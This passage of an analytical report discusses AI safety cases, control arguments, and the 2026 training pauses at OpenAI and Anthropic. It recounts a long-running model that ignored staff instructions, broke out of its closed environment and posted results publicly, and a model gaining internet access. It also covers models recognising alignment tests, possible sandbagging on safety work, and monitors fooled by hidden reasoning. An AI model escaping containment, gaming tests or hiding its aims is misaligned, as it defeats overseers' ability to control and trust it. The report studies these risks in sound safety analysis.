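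Benchmark scores are also easy to check, but they can mislead in a way that a proof can't. Lermen points out that a model can't fake a high score on a test of ability, but it can behave well on an alignment test because it recognises the test. Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Mythos Preview recognised a test in 29% of the transcripts examined, while the model mentioned this in only about 1%. An AI that does research to raise alignment scores might find a method that makes models better at spotting tests. In their work on Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model more aware of tests, but this works only as well as their measure of awareness.

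### Whether AI speeds up safety or capability more

The same difference in how easily people can check results affects which field AI helps most. Lermen expects capability research to speed up much more than alignment research, because it has clear scores to improve and fewer unanswered conceptual questions. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay similarly argued that developers can ultimately judge capability by results such as revenue and can try again if a project fails, while alignment depends on human judgement and a failure might be permanent.

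Chen and colleagues share some of this concern despite their results. Their AI could test hundreds of ideas because each took about half an hour of training. More serious faults might appear only when a model works on its own for days, so each test for them would take much longer. They fear alignment will then improve more slowly than capability.

The argument between Bushnaq and Shlegeris over whether controlled AI would also speed up work on superintelligence depends partly on why AI does poor safety research. Bushnaq added that if scheming obviously made AI less useful for research, solving that problem would give companies even more reason to build smarter AI. If GPT-6 Astra turned out to have underperformed deliberately on safety tasks, that would support Lifland's guess that a scheming model holds back mainly on safety work. If it made unintentional mistakes instead, better ways to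 check AI's work would probably help both safety and capability research. Carlsmith takes some comfort in companies also needing these methods for capability research, but for the same reason, the methods won't necessarily let alignment catch up.

Even if AI favours capability research, it could shorten the delay that alignment needs. Suppose again that alignment needs ten more years of research at the ordinary pace and superintelligence needs five. AI makes some research ten times as fast but doesn't help with the rest:

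| Share of research that AI speeds up | Time to alignment | Time to superintelligence | Delay needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 5 years | 5 years |
| All of it | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 80% of alignment, 90% of capability | 2.8 years | 11 months | 22 months |
| 60% of alignment, 90% of capability | 4.6 years | 11 months | 3 years 8 months |

In the third row, alignment takes about three times as long as superintelligence, up from twice as long without AI's help. But companies would have to delay superintelligence by only 22 months instead of five years. If AI still speeds up 90% of capability research, it lengthens the necessary delay only if it speeds up less than about 45% of alignment research.

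In these figures, alignment research counts as finished only when it is correct. If the institute's worry is justified, people might reach a wrong answer much sooner, believe it, and end the delay too early.

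## Whether developers stop when the argument fails

An inability or control argument protects people only while it holds, so its value depends partly on what the developer does once it fails. In the earlier example of four generations of models, a developer that stopped before using the third ran a total risk of about 0.9%, and one that used all four ran a risk of about 15%. Anyone who can't tell which the developer will do has to average the two risks, weighted by how likely each choice is. If there is a 20% chance it stops, the expected risk is about 12%. To get the expected risk below 2%, people would have to be about 92% sure it will stop.

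### Why Greenblatt expected companies to carry on

In January 2025 Greenblatt argued that AI companies probably couldn't make convincing safety cases for very powerful AI in time, and that they would build it anyway. He meant AI that outperforms the best human experts at almost all cognitive work. A "high-assurance" safety case for such AI would be a detailed, auditable argument that the company's chance of ever causing an existential catastrophe was below about 0.25%.

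That figure was his guess at the risk most people would accept if the alternative was a longer delay, during which people would also die of other causes. He was sympathetic to a limit of 1%. Ideally the whole industry would share a single risk limit, because if ten companies each impose a 0.25% risk, the total is about 2.5%.

The safety case would have to cover theft of the model, people inside the company using it to seize power, and misalignment. To rule out theft, the company would have to withstand the highest-priority hacking operations of the most capable governments. Greenblatt thought no company was likely to manage this within four years without severely reducing its productivity.

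He was also pessimistic about ruling out scheming. If the model's design, its behaviour and experiments with deliberately misaligned models all looked reassuring, he could imagine putting the chance of scheming at about 3%, but he thought there was only about a 15% chance that the evidence would be that good. Even then, the company would need to cut the risk twelvefold to meet the limit. He guessed there was a 40% chance that the company couldn't make a control argument strong enough for a tenfold cut without an unacceptable burden, and a 25% chance that it couldn't do so even for a fourfold cut. A tenfold cut would leave a risk of 0.3%, slightly over the limit before counting theft or a seizure of power.

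Most of the difficulty is in proving safety rather than in being safe. A company might correctly believe that there is an 80% chance its model isn't scheming and still have no way to find out whether the model is scheming.

Help from earlier AI didn't change his conclusion much. He supposed, optimistically, that a company would have a year with AI that tripled the speed of research and another year with AI that made it ten times as fast. After losing about half the benefit to delays and other problems, the company would gain about six extra years of safety work. Roughly five of those would come from the faster AI, so the company would first need a safety case for that AI, at least to show that it wasn't sabotaging the research.

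Greenblatt estimated that if a company built AI that outperformed human experts within four years, it would have less than a 20% chance of successfully making a safety case. He thought the company would have to pause for many years to make one, and would no longer be a serious competitor unless something forced its rivals to pause too. In his view, even the more careful companies usually shouldn't pause alone, because they could use their AI to reduce the danger from everyone else's. The leaders of less careful companies would probably reason the same way about their own companies.

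He therefore expected companies to continue even if they believed they were imposing a 5% risk of existential catastrophe every year. He thought some would stop if they put that risk above 50%, or if they caught a model clearly trying to escape. As further evidence, he noted that few companies had said publicly that it might ever be right to slow down for safety, and that none showed much interest in coordinating with rivals. Company staff have a reason not to say how little delay their employers would tolerate, since an accurate answer would make the company sound reckless.

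Anthropic had come closest to promising to stop. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's first safety policy, in 2023, committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Greenblatt pointed out that a footnote in a later version let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without them. In February 2026 Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy, separating its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following on its own.

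### What the companies stopped in 2026

Since Greenblatt wrote, both OpenAI and Anthropic have interrupted some of their work on safety grounds.

| Announced in 2026 | What stopped | For how long | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI's internal use of a long-running model | Until OpenAI had new safeguards; only limited access returned | Misbehaviour that tests had missed |
| 18 August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | A hacking incident and a model's possible hacking ability |
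| 18 August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold at the announcement | OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment |
| November | OpenAI's training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access |
| 30 November | Anthropic's pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | To improve security and alignment |
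| 30 November | Anthropic's general release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve | Filters not yet good enough |

OpenAI has described the July case most fully, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The case involved a model that works alone for long periods, which also disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in geometry. Earlier models gave up when they hit a restriction, but this one kept trying. On one task, staff told it to post its results only to an internal chat. It instead followed the task's instructions, spent an hour finding a weakness in its closed environment, and put the results on a public website.

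OpenAI withdrew the model and turned its failures into new tests. The company trained it to remember instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows each task from start to finish and can pause it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. In the first several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI saw no serious attempt to get round the safeguards.

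In this case OpenAI found that its evidence was inadequate, stopped, and built a better argument before continuing. But OpenAI itself chose which situations to replay, judged how severe the remaining failures were, and decided that it could resume.

OpenAI's two-week pause in August comes closest, among recorded cases, to a developer stopping because an inability argument had failed. OpenAI had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in its safety policy, and it had just had a hacking incident involving Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company used the pause to strengthen and attack its own research environments and to monitor more of its training. A significant number of other jobs stayed paused until they met the new security standard, with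 priority given to safety and alignment work.

OpenAI reported that these measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that monitoring used computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used. Under its new stopping rule, staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. The rule depends on reliable alerts, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) pointed out that the monitoring relies partly on models' written reasoning, which doesn't always reflect their aims. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

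OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking ability. By 11 September it had launched GPT-6 Astra, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Nine days later it had to pause again, because a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI had worked on network isolation in August, so its judgement that it was safe to resume was probably at least partly wrong. Frontier training is now offline, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported. An automatic stop is more dependable than a rule for staff, because nobody has to decide under pressure to interrupt an expensive run.

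In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its safety guardrails prevented the sort of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. By the end of November, Anthropic was delaying its own training. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, which makes it better evidence of caution than a pause that follows a break-in.

The six-week delay may have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project modelled it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Stopping all AI progress for six weeks would have postponed them by about 15 to 20 times as long. The effect is smaller because the delay applies only to the pretraining of one company's next model, while that company's smaller-scale research and its competitors'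 work continue.

Anthropic says the six weeks are for work on security and alignment, and that work could be useful even if the postponement is only two or three days. The estimate doesn't measure how useful the work would be, but it implies that any benefit would have to come from the work, because the delay itself is so short.

Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Alignment researchers could in principle start using the model during those two weeks, which would give them a small head start on the problem Bushnaq raised, that controlled AI also speeds up work on superintelligence.

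### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

The delays in the table followed incidents or decisions by executives. A threshold written in advance better tests whether a safety policy can constrain the company that wrote it, because the company has less room to decide afterwards what should count as a reason to stop.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, effective 8 July) has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even faster progress.

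Anthropic's account of where it stood changed quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's statement |
|---|---|
| August | Leading indicators point to a speed-up of less than a factor of 2 |
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | This had already happened to it in the past, and it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 alone does not meet the threshold, though this is uncertain |
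| 10 November | It has met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expects |

The October and November statements come from the documents Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, except the one on Mythos 5.2, which is from that model's system card. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages. The last two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

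METR wrote in November that Anthropic's July models might already have crossed this threshold, but according to Zinner, most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. After reading METR's wider assessment of Anthropic's research, Cotra thought the company had crossed it by early November. METR treats the threshold as an early warning, so a company can cross it while its current models are still safe enough to use.

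Allowing Anthropic to act on expectations is sensible because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, and a developer that waits for a clear trend may discover the acceleration months too late. But outsiders can't check a decision based on expectations. METR said that Anthropic's redactions kept it from discussing some evidence, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

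Meeting the threshold called for plans rather than a halt. The policy describes an "eyes on everything" state, in which Anthropic records all critical AI development work and uses AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. The company also plans ambitious security research, as well as alignment assessments that try to provoke misbehaviour and examine the models' internal workings. Future risk reports are to describe its progress, with outside review.

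One of Anthropic's plans was to build an internal method that finds ways past its misuse filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished this on 6 October, well ahead of its January target, after a comparison based on its filters for biological weapons.

None of these plans requires Anthropic to stop training. Amodei announced the six-week delay 20 days later. He presented Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards laws he would like to see, not as a consequence of the threshold. Anthropic also wrote the threshold and can revise it. It clarified the definition in April, and its August report lists the threshold among the parts of the policy that had changed. Anthropic now has to judge for itself whether its response is adequate.

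Anthropic's plans are useful because better records of what models do inside the company would support a control argument. Whether the plans are enough depends on how quickly Anthropic carries them out, because faster AI progress makes its safeguards inadequate sooner.

### How much the pauses prove

The evidence that safety arguments can bind a developer is stronger than it was in January 2025, when Greenblatt could say that almost no company had publicly considered slowing down. Since then, OpenAI has delayed its largest planned training run until it has more evidence of alignment, and has said that structured safety documentation should be required before such runs continue. At a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the possibility of a coordinated pause with rival companies, though Siddiqui noted that agreement might be difficult. The same month, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the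 Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should improve model capabilities more slowly to give risk prevention time to keep up.

The July case is also evidence against Kulveit's expectation that companies would describe their incidents only vaguely. However, most of the interruptions did follow the kind of small, visible incident he considers useful.

On a sceptical reading, developers have delayed only briefly, and on terms they set themselves. OpenAI's two completed training pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, which fits Greenblatt's prediction that companies would delay only a little for safety. Axios wrote of both companies in August, "But neither is stopping." In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz read Anthropic's filing as a statement that it would not slow down on its own, apart from giving outside evaluators access. In the filing, Anthropic described using AI to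 improve AI as the core of its business and warned that it would otherwise lose to its rivals.

Anthropic says it would stop altogether if it came to believe that people cannot build AI safely. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes this commitment but believes that people can build AI safely. He calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts that AI will go well if everyone does their job, without really arguing for it. The promise to stop depends on whether Anthropic still believes AI can be built safely, and a company whose revenue depends on continuing has a strong incentive to keep believing that.

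Dave Karpf, a long-standing critic of technology executives' manifestos, doubts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the AI industry should set its own pace. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. But Anthropic was in the lead when Amodei proposed a slowdown, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company may sincerely want everyone to slow down, but it would also benefit if its rivals did.

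The kind of problem behind each pause matters more than the pause's length. In July and August, OpenAI knew roughly what it had to build: better monitoring, tighter isolation, and training aimed at faults it had already seen. Engineers could finish enough of that work in weeks for the company to resume. If a control argument fails because models have become better than their overseers at finding ways around safeguards, the developer may have to wait for a solution to alignment, and nobody can say how long that would take. Greenblatt doubted that a company would wait for years while its competitors continued, and a two-week stop to repair safeguards doesn't show that it would.

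OpenAI's largest run comes closer to that test, because the company delayed it pending evidence of alignment as well as better security, but OpenAI still decides how much evidence is enough.

The strongest objection to the sceptical reading is that companies haven't yet faced a risk that clearly called for a long halt. Anthropic and METR both considered the risk from the July models low, so a long halt might have been an overreaction. Short pauses now could also make longer ones easier later, because a company that has practised stopping knows which jobs to halt and that it can survive a pause. Still, these points fall well short of showing that a developer will stop when it has the most to lose.

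### Agreed limits on capability

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that competition makes it hard for one company to stop alone. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as people became more capable and more confident in the safeguards. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before it passed a limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

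This is close to what Greenblatt and Shlegeris asked companies to do in 2024, which was to keep their models under control and delay superintelligence. It would also address Greenblatt's main reason for expecting companies to continue, since a careful company would no longer fall behind by waiting. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would focus on how well people can monitor a model. The proposal leaves open where the first limit should be and how a company would pass the check.

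A limit also needs a measure of capability. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, to be used alongside other tests. If a model assigns probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ to the words that actually come next in a text, then

perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

A model that gives the right word a 25% chance every time has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four words, and one that gives it a 50% chance has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so under OpenAI's proposal a model would trigger a check if its perplexity fell below an agreed level.

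Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the problem. But Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company at the limit could stop improving text prediction and use rewards to make the model better at hacking or long research projects. That would be unfortunate for safety, because reinforcement learning is the stage of training that OpenAI paused in August.

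Perplexity is also a poor measure of the abilities that matter most for control. Two models might predict text equally well even though only one can deceive a monitor. Any agreed limit would need to test such abilities directly, and those tests carry the usual risk of sandbagging.

Amodei prefers laws, and the five principles in his November essay include outside testing and a speed limit to keep AI from completely taking over its own improvement. The limit would make each safeguard last longer, even if nobody knew exactly which capability would defeat it.

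Amodei also wants outside evaluators to work inside companies with the same access as employees, and Anthropic has already begun this voluntarily. They could see forecasts and incidents that the public can't, and could object if a company resumed too soon. But unless a law or an agreement gave them the power to halt a training run, the company could carry on despite their objection.
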